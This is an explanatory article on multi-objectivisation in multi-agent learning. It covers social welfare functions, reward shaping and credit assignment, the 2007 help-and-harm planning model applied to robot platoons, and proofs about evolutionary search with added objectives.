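# Multi-objectivisation in multi-agent learning: adding artificial objectives to shape team behaviour and social welfare

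## What it means to add objectives to a team's reward

Multi-objectivisation is a technique for solving a problem with one objective by turning it into a problem with several. The extra objectives are artificial, in that the designer doesn't value them for their own sake and still judges the result by the original, or true, objective. The technique developed in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and vary the best of them. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In a team of such programs, an added objective may be a hint about useful intermediate steps or, as in one planning model from 2007, a measure of how much each member helps or harms the rest.

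### One agent, then several

The learner in reinforcement learning is an agent. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, after which the state changes and a reward arrives. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each available action. A good policy does not simply grab the largest next reward. It maximises the return, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write as

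$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes at once and for 7.29 if it comes three steps later. Since chance usually plays a part, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many runs.

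When a second agent acts in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on the joint policy, the combination of all the agents' individual policies. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) classifies such settings by how rewards are assigned. In a cooperative setting, such as the paper's example of urban traffic control, every agent receives the same team reward. In a competitive setting, such as Go, one side's win is the other's loss. Mixed settings put no restriction on individual rewards, so the agents' interests may partly align and partly conflict.

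### Rewards that are lists

A multi-objective problem replaces the single reward with a vector, a list that has one entry per objective. Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate this with two commuters who start from the same place and are going to the same destination. A taxi has a cost of 20 and a travel time of 10, and two people who both choose it split the fare. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30. Here are three joint policies as the first commuter experiences them, with minus signs so that higher is better:

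| Joint policy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the taxi | −10 | −10 |
| First takes the taxi, second the train | −20 | −10 |
| Both take the train | −5 | −30 |

The shared taxi Pareto-dominates the solo taxi because it takes the same time and costs less. Neither the shared taxi nor the train dominates the other, because one is faster and the other is cheaper. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative dominates it, so this commuter has two Pareto-optimal policies, the shared taxi and the train.

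To choose between them, the commuter needs a scalarisation, a function that turns the list into one number, usually a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, the shared taxi scores −10 and the train −17.5. With 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on time, the train scores higher, at −7.5 to the shared taxi's −10. The two tie when cost has a weight of 0.8. No weights give the solo taxi a higher score than the shared one.

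### When the entries belong to different agents

The same arithmetic works when each entry in the list is a different agent's payoff, but Pareto-optimality is then a weak requirement. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of Chicken, a two-player game in which each player gains by standing firm if the other gives way. In this game, expected returns of (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7) are all Pareto-optimal, though few people would consider them equally good for the pair.

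A social welfare function settles the matter by combining all the payoffs into one number. The three common rules are the sum (utilitarian welfare), the minimum (egalitarian welfare) and the product (Nash welfare). In Chicken all three select (6, 6). They need not agree, as some invented payoffs show:

| Payoffs of two agents | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | 13 | 1 | 12 |
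| (7, 4) | 11 | 4 | 28 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 25 |

A different outcome ranks best under each rule. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) treats all three rules as cases of the generalised p-mean, for strictly positive payoffs. Setting p to 1 gives the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. Setting it to 0 gives the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and at minus infinity only the worst-off agent's payoff counts.

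Results can also depend on whether returns are averaged over runs before or after a fairness rule is applied. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies its rules to expected returns, so the averaging comes first. Suppose two agents alternate between runs, with one receiving 10 and the other nothing. Each averages 5, so the minimum of the averages is 5, but the minimum in every run is 0. The order can therefore change which policy ranks best under the minimum or the product, though not under a weighted sum.

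These disputes disappear with a team reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when all agents receive a common payoff, Pareto optimality and maximum welfare both amount to maximising that payoff. A team reward would therefore seem a natural choice for every team.

A shared reward makes it hard to work out how much each agent contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. If four warehouse robots move pallets while a fifth blocks a doorway, the team's score still rises and all five receive the same positive reward. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes the trade-off between shared and individual rewards. A shared reward secures cooperation, but each agent's learning signal contains noise from the other agents' contributions, and this noise grows with the size of the team. Individual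 rewards avoid the noise and can make learning faster, but they can also lead agents to neglect the group. *COSAC* (2026) addresses credit assignment in teams of language-model agents that act in a fixed order and share one reward.

### Two routes to several objectives

A designer can turn a single objective into several by splitting it into parts, or by keeping it whole and adding supplementary objectives. The definition in *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions* (2008) includes both methods. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2023) call the supplementary objectives helper-objectives in *Multiobjectivization of Single-Objective Optimization in Evolutionary Computation*. Both methods aim to find the best solutions to the original problem.

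If two robots' true objective is the total number of pallets they move per hour, splitting it would mean counting each robot's pallets separately. A plan with counts of (10, 4) is better on the true objective than one with (5, 8), because it moves 14 pallets instead of 13, but neither plan dominates the other when the robots' counts are compared separately. A search that keeps every Pareto-optimal candidate will therefore keep the second plan, which could lead to a better plan or just waste effort. Adding an objective would mean keeping the total as one objective and adding another, say, a score for avoiding collisions.

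The designer must also decide whether to keep the objectives separate or combine them. If they stay separate during the search, the designer can pick the candidate that does best on the true objective at the end. If they are combined into a weighted sum from the start, the added objective becomes reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that multi-objectivisation in reinforcement learning typically serves as a form of shaping, often with variety of behaviour as a further aim. One of its examples is EMOGI, a framework that evolves game-playing agents against one performance objective and several behaviour objectives to obtain a range of playing styles. Later work dropped the performance objective and still obtained variety, though the term "multi-objectivisation" fits that work poorly because it has no true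 objective to improve on.

Multi-objectivisation differs from a problem that has several real objectives from the start. Rădulescu (2024), in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, gives the example of medical treatment, where effectiveness and side effects both matter to the patient. A set of trade-offs is a proper answer to that problem because somebody has to choose among them. In multi-objectivisation, the trade-offs are only an aid to optimising the true objective, and the designer has no use for a policy that sacrifices some of that objective to score well on an invented one.

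Some researchers doubt that the distinction is fundamental. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising a single cumulative reward can express everything we mean by goals. Roijers and colleagues accept that this might be possible in principle, but give cases where it is a bad idea in practice. The weights may still be unknown at planning time, as when a transport authority must price pollution with credits whose market value fluctuates. People may be unable to state their weights at all, for example when comparing a beautiful view with a faster train line. Even with known weights, a non-linear scalarisation can make the resulting single-objective problem much harder to solve. None of these reasons applies to artificial objectives, so they need a different justification.

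### Why optimise anything but the true objective?

If an agent maximises some quantity perfectly, no other target can make it do better on that quantity. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, asked of teams, "Why should a designer of multiagent systems do anything different?" Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier framed the same issue as choosing a private reward for each agent to maximise the whole system's "world utility". The traditional approach gave every agent the world utility as its reward.

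One reason to add objectives is that real learners are far from perfect, and the true reward may be too sparse or too ambiguous for them to learn from. Liu and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to evaluate behaviour and using it to guide the agent while it learns or plans. A designer can use a different function for each.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this on a single agent, a simulated bird that hunts worms at the ends of three corridors. The true reward was for eating worms, and the added reward favoured actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current location. In one version, the bird could not see a worm until it was on top of it. Guided by the true reward alone, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird that moved at random (0.0060). With the best mixture found, which weighted the added reward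 nearly seven times as heavily as the true one, it ate 0.0745. An agent with a proper memory of where it had already looked ate 0.1153 without any added reward.

In another version, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The added reward helped only between these two extremes: at zero steps the bird acted randomly, and at eight or more it could always plan a path to food, so the reward made no difference. The researchers conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own.

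Finding a good guidance reward also takes computation, and Sorg and colleagues found theirs by trying many candidates in simulation. Liu and colleagues instead gave each of two agents a fixed amount of computing time per decision, which it had to divide between planning and learning its own guidance reward. In two simple domains, these teams still earned more team reward than teams that spent all their time planning with the team reward. Part of the gain came from specialisation, since two agents with different guidance rewards can settle into different roles.

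More recently, in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained pairs of simulated chefs in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with a sparse reward. Delivering a three-onion soup earns 20 points, and nothing else earns any. In both kitchen layouts, chefs who learned from that reward alone finished with an average score of 0.0. Small hand-made bonuses for steps such as putting an ingredient into a pot, shared equally between the chefs, raised the score to 65.6 in one layout and 194.8 in the other, with large variation between training runs. The scores count only deliveries, so the bonuses did not inflate them. But in a foraging game where agents could already learn from the task reward, a hand-made bonus sped up early learning but did not improve the final result (0.664 with the bonus against 0.704 without it, well within the noise).

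The other answer is that each agent's own reward sometimes conflicts with the good of the group. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. A situation where every agent gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if they all do so, is called a social dilemma. Better learning does not help, because it only brings the players to defection more reliably.

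An added objective can help, but it does so by changing the players' goals, and therefore the game they are playing. Suppose each player's reward now includes half of the other's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.5. Cooperating is better in both cases, so both players now cooperate.

These two uses need different tests of success. When the added objective is meant to help agents learn a goal they already have, the test is how well they do on the true objective compared with a team that optimised only that objective, using the same learner and training budget. Ideally the best policies stay the same, which potential-based shaping guarantees under certain conditions. When the added objective changes the goal, an agent's original reward no longer measures success, since the player who gives up a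 payoff of 4 for one of 3 has done what the designer intended. The designer instead has to choose a social welfare function in advance, because the sum, minimum and product of the agents' payoffs can each rank a different outcome highest.

A designer can also switch from one use to the other by accident. In one of Urgun and Gungor's kitchens, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients across for the other to cook. When the same bonuses went only to whichever chef performed the rewarded step, the score fell from 65.6 to 0.4. The cook now received the entire bonus for putting an ingredient into the pot, and the other chef, who got no share of it, largely stopped passing ingredients. The bonuses were meant as hints toward a shared goal, but because each chef learned from its own reward, they gave the two chefs different goals.

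## A planning model that counts an agent's help and harm to its team

In the divided kitchen, neither chef's reward reflected what it did for its partner. *Towards a formal framework for multi-objective multiagent planning* (Mouaddib, Boussard and Bouzid, 2007) had already proposed a way to make agents account for such effects. In Rădulescu and colleagues' description, each agent keeps the ordinary objective of a team planning problem and gains two more, its positive impact on the group and its negative impact. They regard this as a form of multi-objectivisation.

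### Planning alone, then adjusting

The ordinary objective comes from a decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), in which several agents share one reward function. Each agent acts on its own observations, which together would reveal the full state. The planner knows the probability of every outcome in advance, so the agents have nothing to learn. Planning is hard because the agents' plans can combine in so many ways. Matignon, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration under Communication Constraints using Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, note that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, so no method can guarantee finding it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving a separate problem for each agent takes only polynomial time.

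The 2007 model reduces computation by having each agent plan alone, then corrects for the effects on other agents that this leaves out. *Stackelberg equilibrium in robot platooning* (Canu, Boussard and Mouaddib, 2008) explains how it works, under the name vector-valued decentralised MDP. Before setting off, each agent computes its best policy as if it were alone. Once under way, it observes the agents within a fixed distance and estimates how each of its possible actions would affect them. It then chooses an action using separate scores for the agent's own progress, its benefit to the group and its harm to the group. The agents never communicate. *Multi-criteria Decision Making for Local Coordination in Multi-agent Systems* (Boussard, Bouzid and Mouaddib, 2007) also has individual interest computed beforehand and group interest computed while the agents are acting.

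Descriptions of the model differ on whether it makes a shared goal easier to reach or changes what the agents want. Rădulescu and colleagues call the original objective "the regular Dec-MDP objective", which would be common to the team, but elsewhere they describe agents with individual rewards. Boussard and colleagues write of conflicts between individual and group interests. The first reading better fits the robot application that Canu and colleagues worked out in detail, in which all the robots are heading for one destination and the added scores replace a joint calculation that would take too long.

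### Scores for a line of robots

Canu and colleagues applied the model to platooning, in which a group of robots forms a line and keeps it while travelling to a goal. They assumed a hostile area where the robots could not use radio, and slippery ground that made the result of each move uncertain. They started from flocking, a 1987 technique for animating groups in which each member stays near the others, avoids crowding them, and heads the same way. They turned each of these three rules into one of the model's scores.

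Own progress, written ER, comes from the heading rule. For the robot in front it is

$$ER(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

where p(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the robot from position s to position s′, and V* is the value of s′ under the policy the robot computed alone. V* depends on the distance to the goal. A robot further back instead scores higher the closer it gets to the free place behind the robot ahead of it, with a small deduction for turning.

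The help score, JER, comes from the rule about staying near the others:

$$JER(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s')\,K(s')$$

K is 1 if at least one robot is behind position s′ and 0 otherwise, so JER is the probability of ending up with a robot behind. A leader that races ahead of its followers scores badly.

The harm score, JEP, covers collisions:

$$JEP(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s') \sum_{j \in D} \sum_{a_j} p(s_j,a_j,s')\,C$$

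D is the set of robots in range, a_j ranges over the actions robot j could take, and C is the penalty for a collision, a negative number. Suppose a robot's move takes it into a doorway with probability 0.8, and one neighbour has a single action that could take that neighbour into the same doorway, with probability 0.5. If C is −10, the doorway contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × (−10) = −4 to the score.

These formulas are rough measures of help and harm. A robot earns the same help score whether one teammate is behind it or five, and the harm score covers only one move ahead. Neither formula uses the teammates' own rewards. Instead, the designers decided in advance what counts as help and harm in a platoon. This is feasible for robots in a line but much harder for a team whose members have varied jobs.

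### Choosing by regret

An agent with three scores per action still has to choose one action. Boussard and colleagues used a rule based on regret, the gap between an action's score on an objective and the best score that any available action achieves on it. Their rule uses the Chebyshev norm, which measures a list of gaps by its largest entry. In its simplest form, with every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, such a rule selects

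$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_c \left(u_c^{\max} - u_c(a)\right)$$

where u_c(a) is the score of action a on objective c. Here is an invented case of a robot approaching a crowded doorway:

| Action | Own progress | Help | Avoiding harm | Sum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An equally weighted sum selects stopping, even though a robot that always stops never reaches its destination. Under the regret rule, good scores on two objectives cannot make up for a terrible score on the third, so the rule selects slowing down, which does not fall far short on any of them.

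Canu and colleagues describe the rule they used, LexDiff, in two incompatible ways. In the first, the robot sorts each action's three scores from highest to lowest and prefers the action with the higher first entry, comparing the next entries if those tie. In the doorway case this would select stopping, since its sorted scores are (1, 1, 0). Later, in a proof, they describe LexDiff as minimising the biggest regret, which would select slowing down. The second description matches the rule of Boussard and colleagues and is probably what Canu and colleagues intended.

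The robots also weighted the scores. An ordinary follower put 0.35 on avoiding harm, 0.33 on help and 0.32 on its own progress. A leader put 0.51 on help, 0.49 on its own progress and nothing on harm. Canu and colleagues report that the order of the weights affected behaviour but their exact values did not. The weights also changed with circumstances. A follower that detected the leader behind it dropped both social scores until it got back into line, and every robot dropped the help score near the destination. The platoon's good behaviour therefore comes partly from hand-written exceptions and partly from the added objectives.

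### What the platoon tests measured

Canu and colleagues compared their robots with a version based on the Stackelberg equilibrium from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first, knowing that the others will respond as best they can, and picks the move that gives it the best result after those responses. Unlike the original leader, the Stackelberg leader worked out how its followers would react when it scored its moves.

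Seven simulated robots ran ten times with each version. The two platoons approached the goal at almost exactly the same speed, but the original was slightly faster near the end because the Stackelberg leader slowed down to avoid breaking the line.

The costs were very different. With A actions and N neighbours, the original leader needs about A distance calculations to find its best move for its own progress. The Stackelberg leader needs up to

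$$N A^2 + A^{N+1} \cdot 3^N$$

since it must consider every combination of its neighbours' actions, each of which can have three results. With five actions and seven neighbours, that is 5 calculations against roughly 854 million. In the simulator, the Stackelberg version became unworkable beyond seven neighbours, while the original took under 0.01 seconds per decision with 50 robots. The gap nearly closes once the line has formed, because the leader then has only one robot near it.

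This is good evidence that the simpler method loses little by ignoring the followers' reactions, at least in a platoon. Both versions used all three scores, so comparing them doesn't show whether counting help and harm improves a team. Testing that would require a third group of robots guided only by their own progress, and a count of collisions and broken lines as well as the distance to the goal.

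The paper also includes a theorem that a leader using LexDiff follows a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if each of its three objectives leads to one. The proof assumes that a single leader policy is best on every objective at once, which means the objectives don't conflict. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the doorway case, or any other in which the leader's progress harms the group.

Rădulescu and colleagues report that, in the 2007 experiments, the added objectives combined with a social welfare function produced good emergent group behaviour in very hard problems, where agents had only partial information. They also say that the work gives no strong guarantees, and they recommend further research on multi-objectivisation as a way to improve team behaviour.

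### Who took it up

Mouaddib's own group in Caen did most of the development. Mouaddib's *Selected Publications* lists precursors on multi-objective multi-agent planning (2005) and regret-based planning (2006), as well as platoon papers up to 2012. One of these, *Collective Decision-Theoretic Planning for Planet Exploration* (2011), extended the platoon model to robots that see only part of their surroundings and save energy by not communicating.

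Matignon and colleagues took a different approach to exploration, where the main way for robots to get in each other's way is to search the same area. Each robot lowers the value of a place if a teammate is likely to go there:

$$V_i(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \big[ V_i(s') - \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}\, P(s' \mid s_j)\, V_j(s') \big] \Big)$$

T is the transition probability, P(s′ | s_j) is the probability that robot j goes from its current position to s′, V_j is the value of s′ to robot j, and f_ij sets how much weight that value gets. Suppose an unexplored room is worth 10 to both robots, the teammate will go there with probability 0.8, and f is 0.5. The room is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 6 to the first robot. A corridor worth 8 to both, with a 0.1 chance that the teammate goes there, is worth 8 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = 7.6, so the first robot takes the corridor.

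Since the robots were identical, each could compute its teammates' values as if it were in their place. If the radio failed, it could use their last known positions to estimate where they had gone. The system ran on real robots and came second in a French robotics challenge, though the placing also reflects the mapping, hardware and driving. The method no longer has the 2007 model's separate score for help, and it now subtracts the expected conflict directly from the robot's own value, so each action gets a single number.

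*Integrated Cooperation and Competition in Multiagent Decisionmaking* (2018), which comes from outside the group, discusses the 2007 model and the exploration work as related research, and criticises them for using neither game theory nor slack. Slack is the amount of a more important objective that an agent may give up to do better on a less important one. The criticism about game theory is fair for those two papers, though Canu and colleagues had added game theory to the platoon model in 2008. The criticism about slack is more serious, because the regret rule gives a designer no direct way to specify that an agent may lose at most 5% of its own progress to help the others.

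### Why help and harm need separate scores

Scoring help and harm separately lets an agent weigh them differently, which a single net score, though simpler, does not. Suppose an action helps two teammates by 2 each and hurts a third by 3. The net impact is +1, so an agent that uses only the net score takes the action. If harm counts double, the score is 4 − 6 = −2 and the agent declines. It declines whenever harm has more than 4/3 the weight of help. An agent that has stored only the +1 cannot apply any such weight, because the same +1 could come from an action that helps one teammate by 1 and hurts nobody.

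The choice of welfare function can also depend on how much harm to a single teammate matters. If the three teammates would otherwise have had 5 each, the action leaves them with 7, 7 and 2. Their sum rises from 15 to 16, but the minimum falls from 5 to 2 and the product from 125 to 98. A designer would therefore want the agent to act if the goal is to raise the sum, but not if it is to protect the worst-off teammate.

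Doubling the weight on harm as a safety margin therefore makes the cautious agent give up 1 point if the true objective is the sum of everyone's rewards. The extra weight could still be sensible if the agent's estimates of harm tend to be too low. Otherwise it changes the goal, and the designer should be able to say which welfare function justifies it.

Separate totals for help and harm don't show how either is spread across teammates. Harm of 3 might mean that one teammate loses 3 or that three teammates lose 1 each, and these score very differently under the minimum rule. Only a list with an entry for every teammate keeps that information, and the list gets longer as the team grows. Dropping the harm score would be worse, because an agent scored only on help can raise its score by doing damage and then repairing it.

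The platoon model used separate scores for a more practical reason. Its help score is a probability and its harm score is a collision cost, so subtracting one from the other would mean little without first deciding how to weigh followers against collisions.

### Measuring an agent's effect on others

A more general model would measure help and harm in the teammates' own rewards. The simplest method is to see how those rewards change after the agent acts. Suppose a warehouse robot puts a crate down in an aisle just as a teammate finishes a delivery, and the teammate's reward rises from 2 on the previous step to 5. By this measure the first robot has helped by 3, though it had nothing to do with the delivery.

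Comparing the result with a default action removes that error. If the robot had stood still, its teammate would have received the same 5, so the robot's impact is 0. Difference rewards apply the same comparison to the whole team's score. To make the comparison, the agent needs a model that can predict what would have happened under the default. The designer also has to choose the default, and that choice can determine whether an action counts as harm. For example, if a robot has been holding a door open for a teammate and lets go, the action is harmful compared with continuing to hold the door but harmless compared with never having been there.

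Both methods miss the crate's effect if they measure only the current step. The teammate might expect a return of 20 over the rest of its shift with the aisle clear, but only 16 with the crate in the way. The impact on expected future return, again compared with standing still, is −4. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2022) takes this longer view by including in an agent's reward the future return that others in its environment can expect. A weight sets how much their return counts, and in experiments in simple grid worlds, different weights produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless.

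The agent needs more knowledge to take the longer view, because it must estimate what each teammate wants and how well that teammate will do from any given state. An error in that estimate becomes an error in the agent's own goal. Matignon and colleagues could avoid most of this problem because their robots were identical.

If the agent only has to rank its actions, it can use the teammate's expected returns of 20 and 16 directly. Any model that scores help and harm separately also needs a baseline, even if nobody has stated one. If the baseline is standing still, leaving the crate is a harm of 4. If the aisle had been blocked anyway and the teammate could have expected only 12, the same 16 would be a help of 4.

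When several agents cause harm together, comparing each agent's action with a default can miscount the harm. Suppose two robots each leave a crate in an aisle that is passable with one crate but not with two, and the blockage does 6 units of harm to a teammate. The aisle would have stayed open if either robot had left its crate elsewhere, so comparison with that default attributes 6 units to each robot, for a total of 12, twice the actual harm. If a third robot also leaves a crate there, moving any one crate would not clear the aisle, so the comparison attributes no harm to any of the three.

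*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) deals with this kind of combined effect among robots trained or designed separately. Its model has two objectives, doing the assigned tasks and limiting harmful side effects, in a strict order of priority. As the title indicates, it also has to divide the blame for joint damage between robots. The platoon model doesn't include that step, and each robot adds up the collisions that its own move might cause.

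### Traffic lights that learn their neighbours' goals

In Dusparic and Cahill's Distributed W-Learning, a reinforcement learning method, each agent learns policies for its own goals and separate policies for its neighbours' goals, instead of using a combined impact score. In urban traffic control, for example, each agent runs the lights at one junction and receives its own reward. A junction that clears its queue quickly may send the cars to a neighbour that is already full. Neighbouring junctions therefore exchange their current states and rewards at every step, so each agent can learn from experience how its lights affect traffic at neighbouring junctions.

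Every policy then nominates an action, and the agent chooses between them using W-values, which estimate how much each policy would lose if the agent did something else. The agent multiplies its neighbours' W-values by a cooperation coefficient between 0 and 1, then follows the policy with the highest resulting value. Suppose a junction's own policy would lose 6 if the junction gave way, and a neighbour's policy would lose 10 if the junction did not hold back its traffic. With a coefficient of 0.5, the neighbour's W-value falls to 5, so the junction follows its own policy. Raising the coefficient to 0.8 makes the neighbour's value 8, and the junction holds back its traffic.

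A W-value is a form of regret, so the method, like the rule of Boussard and colleagues, favours whoever would lose most. The platoon's designers wrote the help and harm scores by hand, whereas a traffic controller learns them from rewards that its neighbours report. Learning this way requires constant communication, which the platoon robots did not have.

Keeping a policy for each neighbour also preserves information about who is affected, which totals for help and harm would lose. But the agent compares the claims individually instead of adding them up. If three neighbours would each lose 4 and the junction itself would lose 6, the junction still takes the action that is best for itself, even with a coefficient of 1. The neighbours then lose 12 in total so that the junction can avoid losing 6.

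## Proofs about search with an extra objective

The platoon tests could not show what the added scores contributed. For much simpler searches, researchers have proved how many steps an extra objective saves or adds. Most of these proofs are about searches over strings of zeros and ones. The search changes a few bits of a string, scores the new string, and then keeps or discards it.

Such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a string that scores higher than all its near neighbours but is not the best overall. It can also wander on a plateau, a region where every string has the same score and so nothing guides the search. Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, explain how an added objective changes both situations. If string A has a higher true score than string B, but B is better on the added objective, the two become incomparable.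 The search can then keep B, which may lead it out of a local optimum. If two strings have the same true score, the added objective can rank them, which gives the search a direction on a plateau. Both changes can also harm the search, because the lost ranking may have pointed towards the best string and the new direction may point away from it.

### Splitting a score in two

Joshua Knowles, Richard Watson and David Corne introduced multi-objectivisation under that name in 2001 and tested it on two problems. One was H-IFF, a function that scores strings of bits. Each bit earns 1 point. The function also divides the string into halves, quarters and so on, and any block of two or more bits, including the whole string, earns its length in points if all its bits are equal. For example, 0011 scores 8, while 0000 and 1111 score 12. Changing any one bit of 0011 lowers the score to 6, so 0011 is a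 local optimum. According to Brandeis University's *The Hierarchical-if-and-only-if (H-IFF) GA test function*, no hill-climber, meaning a search that moves only by small improvements, can solve the function.

Knowles and colleagues split the score into the points from ones and the points from zeros. On these two objectives, 0011 scores (4, 4) and 0111 scores (5, 1). Neither dominates the other, so the search can keep 0111, and one more change produces 1111, which scores (12, 0). No string can dominate the best one after the split, because the true score is the sum of the two objectives and a dominating string would have a higher true score than the best.

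Their other problem was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They picked two cities and split each tour's length into the distance from one to the other and the distance back. Jensen (2004), in *Helper-Objectives*, reports that their two-objective searches beat comparable single-objective searches on both problems. Jensen also found a flaw in the tour split. If distances are the same in both directions, reversing a tour swaps the two objective values without changing the trip, so the search can treat one tour as two different solutions.

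### Helpers that take turns

Jensen kept the true objective and added others, calling them helper-objectives. The main test was job-shop scheduling, in which each job must pass through several machines in a set order. The true objective was to minimise total flow time, the sum of the times at which the jobs finish. Each helper-objective was the finishing time of one job.

Suppose one schedule finishes two jobs at times 2 and 5, for a total of 7, and another finishes them at 5 and 3, for a total of 8. If the second job's finishing time is a helper objective, neither schedule dominates the other. Jensen's algorithm combines old schedules into new ones, and a combination of these two might finish the jobs at 2 and 3, for a total of 5.

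A problem with 20 jobs has 20 possible helpers. Jensen used one or a few at a time, in random order, and gave each an equal share of the run. With one helper at a time, each of the 20 got 0.2 seconds of a 4-second run. Over 24 problems, with 500 runs on each, this version's schedules averaged 6.46% above the best known total, against 7.03% for an ordinary genetic algorithm, and it did better on 20 of the 24 problems. The gain is small but credible, because both algorithms had the same processor time and Jensen tuned each of them separately.

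The average excess rose with the number of helpers used at once, to 7.45% with two, 9.93% with three and 16.70% with all of them. With all the helpers active, no schedule in the population of 100 dominated any other, so the algorithm had almost no basis for preferring one to another. Limiting the number of schedules with identical scores and preventing similar parents from breeding brought the one-helper average down to 6.07%.

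Helpers had a larger effect on the travelling salesman problem. Each helper was the total length of the legs touching a random half of the cities, and the helpers cut the average excess over the shortest tour from 1.44% to 0.86%. But Jensen had found the helpers by "clever guesswork and intuition". In a preliminary study, the scheduling helpers did not improve results when the true objective was the time at which the last job finishes. The order of the helpers can also matter. *Multi-objectivization Inspired Metaheuristics for the Sum-of-the-Parts Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) describes later work in which finding a good order required knowledge of the particular problem.

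Some helpers use no such knowledge. *Specializing Meta Multi-Objectivization as Baseline for Software Engineering Optimization* (2026) lists random noise as one option, along with a solution's age and novelty. Watanabe and Sakakibara, in *Multi-objective approaches in a single-objective optimization environment*, tried noise on standard test functions. It made results worse on the Rastrigin function, whose good local optima cluster around the best point. Computing the second objective at a randomly shifted point improved results on the Schwefel function, whose second-best optimum is far from the best. This fits the idea that noise helps a search make long moves, which are useful only if the best solution is far away.

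### One plateau, two added objectives

These experiments leave open whether the same problem can become both easier and harder, depending on which objective is added. Brockhoff and colleagues proved that it can. Their true objective scores a string x of n bits as

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} n+2 & \text{if } x \text{ is all ones}\\ n+1 & \text{if } x \text{ is one or more ones followed by one or more zeros}\\ \text{number of zeros in } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

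For n = 4, the strings 1000, 1100 and 1110 have equal scores and form a plateau that leads to the best string, 1111. Elsewhere, the score favours zeros, which draws the search away from 1111.

The basic algorithm keeps one string. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original if the copy scores at least as well. The string usually reaches the path with at most two-thirds of its bits equal to one, then moves forwards and backwards along it at random. A random walk needs on the order of n² moves to cover a distance proportional to n. Each move requires flipping one of two particular bits, which takes on the order of n steps. The expected total is therefore on the order of n³ steps, written Θ(n³).

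The multi-objective algorithm, Global SEMO, keeps a set of strings, none of which dominates another. At each step it picks one at random, mutates it as the basic algorithm does, and adds the new string unless a string in the set dominates it. If it adds the new string, it deletes any others that the new string dominates or matches on every objective. With one objective it keeps a single string and works exactly like the basic algorithm, so any difference in speed comes from the added objective.

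Brockhoff and colleagues added either the number of ones or the number of zeros, both to be maximised. Here is the case of n = 4:

| String | True score | Ones | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1000 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1100 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1110 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1111 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

If the added objective is the number of ones, 1110 dominates 1100, which dominates 1000. Each step along the path towards 1111 is now an improvement, and 1111 dominates every other string. The expected time falls to O(n² log n).

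The proof follows the string with the most ones, which the search replaces only with a string that has at least as many. If the string has k ones, the search picks it with a probability of at least about 1/n, and flipping any of its n − k zeros then gives a string with more ones. The expected wait for this is at most about n²/(n − k) steps. Adding up the waits for every k gives n²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows as n² log n. The search can also leave the path. For example, it can go from 1100 to 1111 through 1101, which has a true score of only 1 but which the search keeps because it has more ones than 1100.

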